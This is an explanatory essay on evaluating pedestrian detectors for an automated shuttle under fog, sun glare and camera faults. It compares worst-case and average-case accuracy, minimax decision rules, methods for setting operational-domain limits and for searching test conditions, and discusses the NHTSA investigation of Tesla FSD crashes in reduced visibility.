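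A large fleet of cars can meet rare conditions every day. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quotes a post on X in which the company wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years and that its global fleet covers that distance every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, a situation that one driver meets once in 50 years would arise somewhere in the fleet about 410 times a day. Tesla said the mileage meant that its driving software could react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. The mileage does give Tesla more examples to learn from, but it also creates more occasions on which the software can fail. NHTSA asked the company whether the post was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has.

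Critics of worst-case testing can accept this arithmetic, because average-case testing uses both factors in $N p_{\text{fail}}$. Worst-case accuracy would be the same if the failure probability rose to one in a thousand, even though the fleet would have 1,000 times as many failures. The exposure argument establishes how small a failure probability the manufacturer needs, but it gives no reason to search for failures rather than estimate their probability.

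Defenders can reply that the failure probability may be impractical to estimate. To conclude with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million independent encounters without a failure, which would take the town's shuttle 50 years. Simulation and methods for estimating rare events reduce the time needed, but their estimates depend on how well the simulator and the assumed weather match reality. While the estimate is uncertain, the manufacturer can search for failures and repair the ones it finds.

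### Decisions when nobody knows the odds

Worst-case accuracy has a property that no estimate from a single distribution has. On the same test images,

$$A_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; A_{\text{avg}} \quad \text{for every distribution } P \text{ on } \Theta .$$

A worst-case accuracy of 90% guarantees an average accuracy of at least 90%, whether the town has fog once a year or every morning. An image scores 1 on worst-case accuracy only if the detector is right under every allowed condition, in which case it also scores 1 on average accuracy. Otherwise it scores 0 on worst-case accuracy, and its average can't be lower than that. The guarantee still holds if the timetable or climate changes, provided the new conditions lie inside $\Theta$. However, it applies only to the true minimum, not to a search's overestimate of it.

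When the odds of each kind of weather are the same for every photograph, accuracy under the worst single condition is also a valid bound, and often a much tighter one. In the earlier case of failures at scattered sun angles, this bound was 99.8% instead of 90%.

*Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) describes the same advantage in computer science. With a good worst-case guarantee, users don't have to work out which inputs matter in their own application, so such guarantees suit general-purpose tools such as a programming language's default sorting routine. By the same reasoning, a worst-case guarantee would be more useful to a manufacturer that sells one detector to towns with very different weather than to a single town that has its own records.

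The decision rule behind this argument comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) he treated a decision under uncertainty as a game against nature. The decision-maker picks an action $d$, nature is in some state $\theta$, and the result is a loss $L(d,\theta)$. Wald's minimax rule selects the action whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$d^{*} = \arg\min_{d}\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; L(d,\theta).$$

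Wald thought that someone who does not know nature's choice might reasonably act as if nature wanted to maximize their loss, though he granted that it can hardly want this.

Suppose the town has to choose between two detectors and measures the harm from their errors in euros per hour of operation.

| Detector | Ordinary weather | Thick fog with low sun | Largest cost | Expected cost if the fog takes up 0.3% of hours |
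|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.30 |
| B | 3 | 40 | 40 | 3.11 |

Minimax selects detector B. Bayesian statisticians object that this rule ignores what the town knows about its weather. They express such knowledge as probabilities, even when it is incomplete, and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. B costs about €7,300 more than A over a year's 4,000 running hours, and minimax would still select it if the fog occurred for only one hour in a million years.

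The town can make the Bayesian choice without an exact figure, because Detector A has the lower expected loss whenever the fog takes up less than about 3.2% of the hours. Three years of records with only a handful of such mornings can't give the exact share, but they can make it very unlikely that the share is ten times the estimate. Minimax is easier to defend in a town that has no records, or whose records don't show whether the share is above or below 3.2%.

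Another way to handle ignorance is to treat every condition as equally likely, but the result then depends on how the conditions are divided. The mathematician John Milnor identified this weakness in "Games Against Nature" (1954), which compares rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown against ten properties a sensible rule might have. One is that listing the same state of nature twice should not change the choice. With equal weights on the two columns of the table, detector B has the lower average cost, 21.5 against 50.5 for A. If the evaluator divides ordinary weather into 40 types with the same costs, the averages become 3.9 for B and 3.4 for A, so the choice switches to A although neither the detectors nor the weather has changed. The equal weights in the ImageNet-C benchmark have the same weakness, since its score depends on how finely its designers divided the corruptions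 into types.

Minimax avoids this problem because repeating a column can't change the largest number in a row. But it is sensitive to a single extreme column. If dense smoke blinds both detectors at a cost of €500 an hour, minimax rates them as equal, however much they differ in other conditions. Milnor showed that no rule can have all ten properties, so an evaluator who rejects probabilities still has to choose which defect to accept.

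Roughgarden gives an example in which worst-case analysis fails to rank real methods. A computer with a small fast memory has to decide which stored page to remove when it needs room. Textbooks recommend removing the page that has gone unused longest, because programs tend to reuse pages they used recently. Yet for any rule that doesn't use randomness, somebody can construct a sequence of requests in which every requested page is missing from the fast memory. All such rules therefore have the same worst case, so the analysis can't show that the textbook rule works better in practice.

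Worst-case analysis can favour a method that is slower in practice. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which the simplex method, a standard way of solving large planning problems, takes exponentially long. The ellipsoid method, the first alternative with a good worst-case guarantee, is not competitive with simplex in practice. Roughgarden writes that, outside security, the assumption that inputs depend adversarially on the chosen algorithm is "rather paranoid and incoherent".

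Researchers got a useful ranking of the memory rules by limiting requests to sequences with a stated degree of repetition and proving guarantees for each degree. An evaluator could similarly report the shuttle's worst accuracy at visibilities above 500 metres, above 200 metres and above 50 metres. This might reveal a clear difference in lighter fog between two detectors that both fail in the thickest fog, and the town could compare each visibility limit with its own records.

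### When one condition defeats many vehicles

The calculations so far have treated failures as independent, but weather often makes them happen together. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of 15 in a row, enough to make a collision unavoidable in the thickest fog, would be $0.02^{15}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-26}$. But glare from a low sun lasts much longer than the second and a half it takes to capture 15 images. If the glare that causes one miss also causes the next 14, the chance is close to 2%.

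Failures can also coincide across vehicles. Suppose 20 vehicles are on an east–west road at sunrise, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given morning. If they fail independently, two or more fail on the same morning about once in 5,300 mornings. If the only cause is the sun at a critical angle, all 20 fail together once in 1,000 mornings. The average number of failures is the same, but the second case could cause 20 collisions within minutes and require every ambulance in the town at once.

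Shared causes also weaken backup equipment. Engineers sometimes describe the problem with a beta factor, $\beta$, the share of one unit's failures that also disable the other. If each of two cameras fails with probability $p$, both fail with probability of about

$$\beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2 .$$

If each camera fails with probability $p$ of one in 1,000 and the failures have no shared causes, both cameras fail together about once in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause such as glare, both fail 100 times as often, about once in 10,000. Random tests of one camera at a time would not reveal the difference.

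Critics can answer that this is a reason to sample differently. An evaluator can draw whole mornings at random, run every vehicle and camera through each one, and count how many fail together. This also prevents the common mistake of overcounting evidence, since 10,000 images from four foggy mornings may be worth little more than four independent observations of fog. An evaluator who prefers to search can instead look for the single sun angle and visibility at which the most vehicles fail at once.

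### A federal investigation of crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) show that ordinary bad visibility can be dangerous for a camera-based system. FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), into four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

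NHTSA had counted nine crashes by the time it closed this preliminary phase in March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and that it introduced software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

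Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash. The company concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The warning software was meant to protect against perception failures, but a safeguard that relies on the same cameras as the driving software can fail for the same reason.

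NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. This phase focused on whether the system detects degraded visibility and alerts the driver early enough to respond (NHTSA, 2026). In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test the warning software. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, gave Tesla until September 23 to complete eight of its answers. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case.

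The Tesla case supports testing for natural conditions, but it is weaker evidence for searching the rare conditions in $\Theta$. NHTSA calls glare, fog and dust "relatively common", so a test that sampled enough drives in those conditions might well have exposed the problem. The nine crashes also do not give a failure probability. NHTSA suspects under-reporting, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying such crashes consistently. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. Those figures would help establish a crash rate per mile, but calculating the rate in fog would also require the mileage driven in fog.

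### How engineers design for extreme weather

Engineers in older fields have long designed for extreme natural loads without supposing that anyone chose them. US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes specify a family of standard gusts. The reference gust speed is 56 feet per second (about 17 metres per second) at sea level and falls with altitude. The distance over which the gust builds to full strength ranges from 30 to 350 feet (about 9 to 107 metres). The manufacturer has to test enough distances in this range to find the one that produces the critical response for each load on the aircraft. The rules therefore require a worst-case search over a set of natural perturbations.

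Defenders of worst-case testing can fairly cite this as a precedent, but engineers usually use probability to set the limits of the search. Flood planners work with a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, so a building that stands for 50 years has about a 39% chance ($1-0.99^{50}$) of experiencing at least one. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, a Dutch government committee weighed the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent. For the most densely populated part of the coast, it recommended protection against a water level with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a year, a standard that wouldn't be justified for a field where flooding does no harm.

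The town could follow the same procedure. It would first set the rarest combination of fog and low sun that the shuttle must handle, using a longer return period if a failure would do more harm, and then search everything within that limit. Frequency would determine which conditions enter $\Theta$, but within $\Theta$ the test would give rare and common conditions equal weight. A fog that occurs for one hour in a million years would fall outside the limit, which answers the objection that minimax gives it full weight.

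Image models need a more thorough search than dikes. A dike that holds back four metres of water will normally hold back three, so one calculation at the design level covers the milder cases. A detector may work with the sun 2 degrees above the horizon and fail at 4 because a reflection appears only at the higher angle. Testing only the most extreme allowed condition would miss that failure. The gust rules are a better guide than the dike rules because they require manufacturers to check conditions within the range as well as at its ends.

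Aircraft icing shows how much the choice of test limits matters. For decades, US rules defined the icing conditions an aeroplane had to withstand by air temperature, the amount of liquid water in the cloud and drop size. In 1994, an ATR 72 airliner flew through freezing drizzle near Roselawn, Indiana, where the drops were larger than the rules covered. Ice formed on the wing behind the area the de-icing system could clear, the pilots lost control, and all 68 people on board died. The US regulator added larger drops to its certification rules in 2014.

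## Deciding which conditions the test covers

The shuttle's detector could fail in conditions outside the test limits, as the ATR 72's icing protection did. But if the limits are too wide, a single extreme condition that never occurs on the route can determine the worst-case score.

### How the limits change the score

Suppose an evaluator tests the detector on 1,000 photographs at visibilities down to 100 metres, and 20 of them fail somewhere in that range. Worst-case accuracy is 98%. The evaluator then lowers the limit to 50 metres, and another 500 photographs fail in the added fog. Worst-case accuracy drops to 48%, although the detector is the same. Adding conditions can never raise this score, because a photograph that has already failed still fails, and one that has passed gets more chances to fail. If $\Theta'$ contains all of $\Theta$, then

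$$A_{\text{worst}}(\Theta') \;\le\; A_{\text{worst}}(\Theta).$$

Average accuracy can move either way. If the added conditions receive a share $q$ of the probability and the old ones keep their relative odds, the new average is

$$A_{\text{new}} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{old}} + q\,A_{\text{added}}.$$

Suppose the detector averages 99% when visibility is above 100 metres and 60% in the added fog, where visibility is 50 to 100 metres. If the fog takes up 0.1% of the running time, it lowers the average by only 0.04 points. If an evaluator instead draws visibility evenly between 50 and 2,000 metres, the fog makes up 2.6% of the draws and the average falls to 98.0%. Raising the upper limit to 10,000 metres then raises the average to 99.4%, because four-fifths of the draws now come from clearer air, where the detector is right 99.8% of the time. A developer could therefore raise an average score by adding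 easy conditions, without changing the detector, but could not raise a worst-case score by adding conditions of any kind.

Widening the set of test conditions doesn't always lower worst-case accuracy, since the worst condition may already be in the set. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied small networks that steer a simulated car. At each camera position they blended a clear image with a foggy one, from 0% to 100% fog, and calculated how far the fog shifted the steering on average along the road. For a network trained only in clear weather, the shift was 0.69 times what the car could tolerate at full-strength fog, but 1.01 times at a 41% blend. With a low sun the figures were 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%. An evaluator who calculated the shift only at full strength would have passed the network in both conditions. The measure is imperfect,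 though, because the network also left its lane on every simulated drive at full strength.

### From a written domain to parameter ranges

An ODD usually starts as a list of words such as "daylight" and "light fog". *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) turns such a list into parameters, each with a range of allowed values and, where it matters, a record of how often the values occur. It sorts the parameters into environmental ones such as weather, operational ones such as speed, and ones that describe the health of the system. Sun elevation and visibility are environmental parameters, and the roll of a loosening camera is a system health parameter.

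For the shuttle, the conversion might look like this:

| Attribute in the ODD | Physical quantity | Source of the limits | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight operation | Sun elevation | Almanac and timetable | 0 to 60 degrees |
| Fog in which the shuttle can still stop | Visibility | Stopping distance, weather station, sensor on the route | 50 to 2,000 metres |
| Camera mount within tolerance | Camera roll | Inspection log | 5 degrees either side of level |

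The upper limit on sun elevation is the height of the midsummer noon sun at about 53 degrees north. The visibility limits need more care because the nearest weather station may be on an open airfield, while the shuttle passes a river where fog collects. It is worth waiting a season to collect readings from a sensor on the route.

The evaluator also has to match the physical quantity to a setting in the simulator. Vassilev and colleagues set fog, rain and cloud as percentages of the simulator's range, so a town would have to measure visibility at each setting before comparing the settings with its weather records. Even a good physical match may not be enough. Ghalan and colleagues reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well with a standard fog formula, but the formula's fog affected their network far more than the simulator's did.

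The list of attributes can also be too short. A low sun produces a reflection on a wet road that it does not produce on a dry one, yet both scenes have the same elevation, visibility and roll. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for inputs that appear to lie inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter. They warn that software may be unable to detect such inputs in operation, so testers should look for missing parameters before the test.

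### Combinations that cannot occur

A box is the easiest set to write down, but some of its corners may be impossible. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a model for use during take-off, at altitudes up to 15,000 feet and speeds up to Mach 0.4. One corner of this box is an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways. In their simulations, Vassilev and colleagues combined three settings each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, which gives 972 scenes, including 216 with rain but no clouds.

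The shuttle's box acquires impossible corners as soon as the town adds the direction of the sun, which it might do because glare is worst when the sun is straight ahead. At latitude $\varphi$, a sun elevation $e$ and a direction $a$, measured from north, can occur together only if

$$-0.398 \;\le\; \sin\varphi\,\sin e + \cos\varphi\,\cos e\,\cos a \;\le\; 0.398 .$$

The middle expression is the sine of the sun's angle north or south of the equator, which never exceeds 23.4 degrees. At 53 degrees north, this joint constraint rules out more than half of the box. A sun 60 degrees up must be due south, and a sun on the horizon is always within about 42 degrees of due east or due west. The town could therefore ignore a search result in which the detector fails with the rising sun at the end of a north–south street. A simpler way to impose the constraint is to vary the date, the time and the shuttle's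 place on the route, and calculate the sun's position from them.

Fog and sun elevation constrain each other less strictly. Fog often thins as the sun climbs, and the town's records might suggest that for elevations above 20 degrees, visibility in metres is at least

$$v \;\ge\; 50 + 20\,(e-20).$$

This would remove about 14% of the rectangle of elevations and visibilities, including 50-metre fog under a high summer sun. But the constraint is based on a few years of observations, and one noon of thick sea fog would violate it. The evaluator should ask a meteorologist before relying on it, and should leave a margin.

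The strength of fog or darkness at one point on a road also limits what it can be at the next. Ghalan and colleagues trained another network on fog, night and low sun, and it stayed in its lane in all three on the simulated arterial road. No single strength of fog or darkness pushed its average steering out of tolerance. But when they let the strength vary freely at each of 133 camera positions, about 14 metres apart, the worst combinations reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Fog comes in patches, but it hardly alternates between clear air and full thickness every 14 metres, and night does not alternate with daylight along a road. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would make the fog test more realistic, and the network might then pass.

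### Adding the condition of the camera

Weather records don't include camera faults such as scratched lenses. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) proposes a way to cover them. The approach builds on situation coverage, which divides a system's circumstances into a grid and checks that every cell is examined.

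Experts list the faults and stresses that change the brightness or position of pixels. They give each one a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", and note which ones depend on each other. The evaluator then tabulates the combinations and removes those that contradict the dependencies. Each remaining row becomes the condition attached to a safety requirement. In one example, a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing must locate the pedestrians on or near the crossing when the camera has no degradation, which is the condition in the first row.

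Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 factors in five groups, whose grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Only the grid for wear and damage in use omits any combinations, because dependencies between its factors reduce it from 144 rows to 108. Giving each group its own grid keeps the total to a manageable 252 rows, but no row combines a scratched lens with low light, since these belong to different groups. Combining all five grids would produce about 81 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work.

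The states need numerical definitions before anyone can test them. A "high" scratch is currently defined as one that impairs object detection, so no detector could meet a requirement to detect pedestrians reliably through it. The town would do better to define scratches by their width and position on the lens. Shahbeigi and colleagues have not tried the method on a detector, so for now its value is as a checklist that helps testers remember to include the camera.

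### Three sources for the limits

If the limits come from the ODD, a pass applies to everything the shuttle is allowed to meet. But the limits are only as accurate as the ODD, which people often write before they have data. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft can exceed the specified Mach 0.4, so the actual range might extend to Mach 0.5.

A percentile of recorded conditions suits a town whose ODD specifies only "light fog". The town could set the lower limit at the visibility that the route exceeds in 99.9% of running hours. This excludes 4 of the year's 4,000 hours and, at the average rate, 60 encounters with pedestrians. If the town also excludes 0.1% of hours for each of the other two parameters, up to 0.3% of hours may fall outside the box. The limit is easy to explain and update, but it depends on the few foggy mornings in the record. The shuttle will also still run in the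 excluded weather unless someone keeps it off the road.

The third option is to include whatever people can still recognize. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured this limit with about 2,000 participants, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. For eight kinds of image change, including frost, blur and low contrast, they estimated the point at which human accuracy began to drop, on a scale of visual change from 0 (no visible loss) to 1. The limit was 0.98 for blur and 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for shifts in colour. The ImageNet-C benchmark stopped short of the human limit for frost, blur and noise, and went beyond it for brightness. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the approach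 to 14 corruptions over the full range of severity and found a wider gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown.

The human standard is attractive for a shuttle that replaces a driver, since passengers would expect it to see at least what the driver saw. It also works with either kind of test. Hu and colleagues drew changes at random within the human range and required average accuracy to be no lower than on the original pictures. None of the 13 models met this requirement with 95% confidence. But a human limit doesn't account for the weather in a particular town, and Hu and colleagues note that heavy snow matters less to cars in the tropics. A driver also looks at the road for longer than a fifth of a second.

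Images can also contain information that people fail to use. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that people did better than guessing in 54 of 65 distortion conditions. It suggests that the most severe conditions, where people only guessed, contain little or no recognizable information. But in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which tested six artificial distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 participants in most cases. Training one model on the same distortions raised its accuracy from 25% to 67% on pictures covered in stickers, and from 45% to 81% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics. Many images that the model had at first got wrong therefore still contained enough information to identify them, and the same may be true of images that people can't recognize. This makes the human limit better as a minimum for $\Theta$ than as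 a maximum. If people struggle to see pedestrians on the route on some mornings, the town still needs to know what the detector does then.

### When the answer is lost or the right response changes

A severe enough perturbation removes the information a model needs from the image. If a test included fog so thick that no pedestrian was visible in any photograph, every detector would have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

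Riccio and Tonella's software-testing study, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), calls an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images from five test generators, but the original label was no longer correct for some of them. An evaluator therefore has to check both that the image is recognizable and that its original label still applies. A pedestrian blurred until people confidently call it a post would pass only the first check.

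Deleting the lost images is reasonable in a test of labelling, but in a test of the shuttle it would hide the conditions in which the shuttle should respond differently. The shuttle cannot see a pedestrian 60 metres away in 50-metre fog, but it can slow down. On wet asphalt, halving its speed to 20 km/h cuts its stopping distance from 37 metres to about 12. The evaluator can divide $\Theta$ by the response each condition requires. In ordinary conditions, the detector has to find the pedestrian in time for a stop from full speed. In thicker fog, the shuttle has to slow down and find the pedestrian within the shorter distance. Beyond a further limit, it has to stop or hand over to a person.

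Two road tests by Vassilev and colleagues suggest that a slower vehicle has time to recover from a temporary miss. In both, a person partly hid a stop sign from an approaching car. At 40 km/h, five object detectors together became confident of the sign only about 13 metres away, well short of the 19 metres needed to stop. At 16 km/h, they found it at 28 metres, lost it at about 10, and recovered it at 7, just before the 6 metres needed to stop. Each test was a single run with a human driver in control.

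A shuttle that drove very slowly in all weather would pass such a test, so the evaluator also has to count how often it slows down for no reason. Handing control to a person counts as a correct response only if that person has time to take over.

### Compound extremes and a narrower domain

Vassilev and colleagues also ran 1,056 simulated scenes with more extreme settings. The car travelled at 48 km/h, and the five detectors' average confidence in a stop sign had to reach 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign. In one scene, a tree partly covered the sign, and the weather combined full cloud, the heaviest rain, 57% fog and a sun at 10 degrees. Confidence was about 0.70 at the required distance, rose above the threshold at 19.55 metres, fell again, and settled only at about 8 metres. Vassilev and colleagues judged this scene to be "far outside its defined ODD".

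The tree and the weather appeared together, so the scene does not show how much each contributed. In a clear-weather scene where a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, confidence was close to zero at the same distance, so bad weather was not necessary for failure. The result in the storm was worse than the threshold suggests, because 25.55 metres is the stopping distance on a dry road, and the car would need about 51 metres on wet asphalt.

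The conclusion about the ODD is harder to accept, because Vassilev and colleagues state no limits for it before they report the failures. They hope to use such failures to work out where a system can operate safely, which is a sensible aim. But if every failure counts as evidence that the scene lay outside the ODD, no system can fail inside it. A developer whose detector fails in fog could then raise the minimum visibility from 50 to 200 metres, which would remove those failures from the test and raise worst-case accuracy without any change to the detector.

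Defenders of narrower limits can reply that such limits are a legitimate way to make a system safer, provided that the system stays within them. Kaakai and colleagues describe a model that lacks data for take-offs below sea level, so its designers restrict it to altitudes of zero and above. The aircraft will still take off from airports below sea level, so the software around the model has to recognize those inputs and send them to another function instead. By the same reasoning, a shuttle tested only in visibility above 200 metres has to stay out of thicker fog, and the town needs an instrument other than the camera to measure the fog.

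Enforcing the narrower ODD reduces service. If visibility drops below 200 metres in 60 of the year's 4,000 operating hours, the town loses 1.5% of its service. If the detector fails only when the sun is also low, which happens in 12 of those 60 hours, a joint limit on fog and sun would keep the service running for the other 48. Passengers can check either limit against the timetable, so a developer can't narrow the domain without someone noticing.

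The test also has to extend somewhat beyond the limit the town enforces. A sensor that can overstate visibility by 25% may read 200 metres when the true figure is 160, so $\Theta$ should go down to at least 160. Fog can also thicken between stops, so the evaluator should include the worst visibility likely to develop before the shuttle can reach a safe place to wait.

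## Searching for the worst condition and interpreting what is found

Once the limits of the test are set, the evaluator has to find out, for each photograph, whether any allowed combination of sun elevation, visibility and roll makes the detector miss the pedestrian. Evaluators do this by trying values of $\theta$ and recording the detector's outputs. They commonly choose those values in one of three ways, and the choice can change the same network's score by more than 30 percentage points.

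### Three search methods

In a grid search, the evaluator picks evenly spaced values of each parameter and tries every combination. If parameter $i$ takes $m_i$ values, each photograph needs $m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_d$ runs of the model. At 1,000 simulated images a second, the shuttle's grid of 26,840 combinations would take about seven and a half hours for 1,000 photographs. Adding a fourth parameter with ten values, such as the depth of water on the road, would increase that to about three days. The evaluator can save time by moving on to the next photograph after the first failure, but it is usually better to finish the grid and record every result. The full results show the share of conditions that cause failure for each photograph, and the condition under which the model fails on the most photographs.

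Worst-of-$k$ sampling takes less computation. The evaluator draws $k$ values of $\theta$ at random from $\Theta$, runs the model on all of them, and counts the image as wrong if any of the $k$ answers is wrong. This takes $k$ runs per image however many parameters $\theta$ has. With $k = 1$ the result estimates average accuracy, and as $k$ grows it approaches worst-case accuracy.

Gradient search uses the model's own calculations to decide where to look next. The evaluator starts from a random $\theta$, works out how the loss $L$ would change if each parameter changed slightly, and takes a small step in the direction that raises it:

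$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi_\Theta\big[\theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(T(x;\theta_t),\,y)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\Theta$ moves any value outside the perturbation set back to the nearest allowed one. Each step requires a forward pass through the network to get the output and a backward pass to get the gradient. The evaluator also needs the model's weights and a differentiable transformation, but many simulators do not provide derivatives. Grid search and worst-of-$k$ need only the model's outputs, so a town could run them on a detector whose manufacturer keeps the weights secret.

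### The first comparison, on rotated photographs

Engstrom and colleagues compared the three methods in 2017. The networks they tested are now outdated, but the comparison still shows why the choice of method matters. For the rotations and shifts described earlier, they used 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, giving $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ combinations per image. Their gradient search took 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range, which is enough to cross the whole range twice and requires at least 400 passes through the network.

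The experiments used ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten. The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard network with one trained on images with small, deliberately misleading pixel changes. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

| Network | Unchanged images | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid of 775 |
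|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-adversarial training | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |

On ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy barely more than a single random draw did. On CIFAR-10, gradient search lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 30 points, slightly less than one random draw did, while the grid lowered it by about 90. An evaluator who relied on gradient search would have missed about two-thirds of that 90-point drop. Ten random draws found far more failures than gradient search with a small fraction of the computation.

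Engstrom and colleagues explained this by plotting the loss for individual images as the angle and the sideways shift varied. Gradient search works well if the loss rises steadily towards the worst condition, but the plots showed many low peaks and, for handwritten digits, also large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. A search that climbs the nearest low peak stops there, even if the network fails at another angle. They also marked the angles that fooled the ImageNet network for 50 random photographs, and found that the network could misclassify a photograph at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one, and misclassify it again beyond that.

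Gradient search is the standard way to find the worst pixel changes, and it usually works because the peaks it reaches tend to have similar heights. It fails on rotations, possibly because a search over only three parameters has fewer ways to climb off a low peak than one over a hundred thousand pixels. Software that works for pixel attacks may therefore not find the worst weather conditions.

The experiment also gives critics of worst-case testing a reason to search for the worst condition, at least while training a model. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the ImageNet training images, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% under random draws but only from 31% to 33% under the grid, and it fell from 76% to 66% on unchanged photographs. They then trained a network on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. It scored 76% on unchanged photographs, 73% under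 random draws and 53% under the grid. Training took about six times as long, but the network was more accurate than the randomly trained one both on average and in the worst case.

### How the score depends on the number of draws

Suppose a photograph fails under a share $p$ of the conditions in $\Theta$. All $k$ independent draws pass with probability $(1-p)^k$, so, as with the repeated trials considered earlier, the chance that at least one exposes the failure is

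$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

The table gives this chance for several values of $p$ and $k$.

| Share of conditions that fail | 10 draws | 100 draws | 775 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 54% |

Ten random draws will find most failures that fill a tenth of the perturbation set, but very few that fill a thousandth. A 95% chance of finding a failure that fills a fraction $p$ of the set takes about $3/p$ draws, or 3,000 when $p$ is 0.1%. A grid always hits a box-shaped region that is wider than the grid's spacing in every direction, but it can miss a narrower one every time. In the ImageNet experiment, the spacing was 2 degrees of rotation and 12 pixels of shift.

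Averaging over the test images gives the expected worst-of-$k$ score:

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[(1-p_{\text{fail}}(x))^k\big],$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}(x)$ is the failure probability under uniform draws from $\Theta$. This formula can reveal how failures are spread among the images. The standard ImageNet network failed on 36.6% of single random draws. If every photograph had the same failure probability, only $0.634^{10}$, or about 1%, would survive ten draws. In fact 48% did. Most of the failures must therefore come from photographs that fail under many conditions, including some that the network also gets wrong when nobody has rotated them. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted failures on the grid. Most images failed at only a few of the 775 points, but a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of them or more.

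A worst-of-$k$ score means little without the value of $k$ and the list of parameters. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) added stretching and slanting to rotation and shifts, for six parameters in total. One network for handwritten digits, trained on the worst of ten transformations of each image, scored 76% under worst-of-10 and 40% under worst-of-100. Someone who saw only the 76% would have thought the network handled most digits under every transformation. Even 40% is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst transformation, because a full grid over six parameters is hardly practical. Ten values of each would take a million runs per image.

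Barbany Mayor also tried a gradient-free search that learns from earlier tries. It starts from one transformation, tests a random one nearby, keeps whichever is worse for the model, and widens or narrows its steps according to how often it succeeds. On standard digit networks with only rotation and shifts, 100 tries of this search reduced average accuracy to 38%, while ten random tries reduced it to 27% and the grid reduced it to 0%. Barbany Mayor suggests that the method samples too little near the limits of the set, where the failures usually lie. An evaluator can therefore check a guided search against the same number of random draws, and should not trust it to find the worst case if it finds fewer failures.

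### When a search reverses a ranking

The ranking of the two CIFAR-10 networks depends on the test. The standard network scores higher under random draws (60.93% to 58.33%) and slightly higher under worst-of-10, but lower under the full grid (2.80% to 6.02%). An evaluator would therefore have preferred the standard network after ten draws but the other network after running the full grid.

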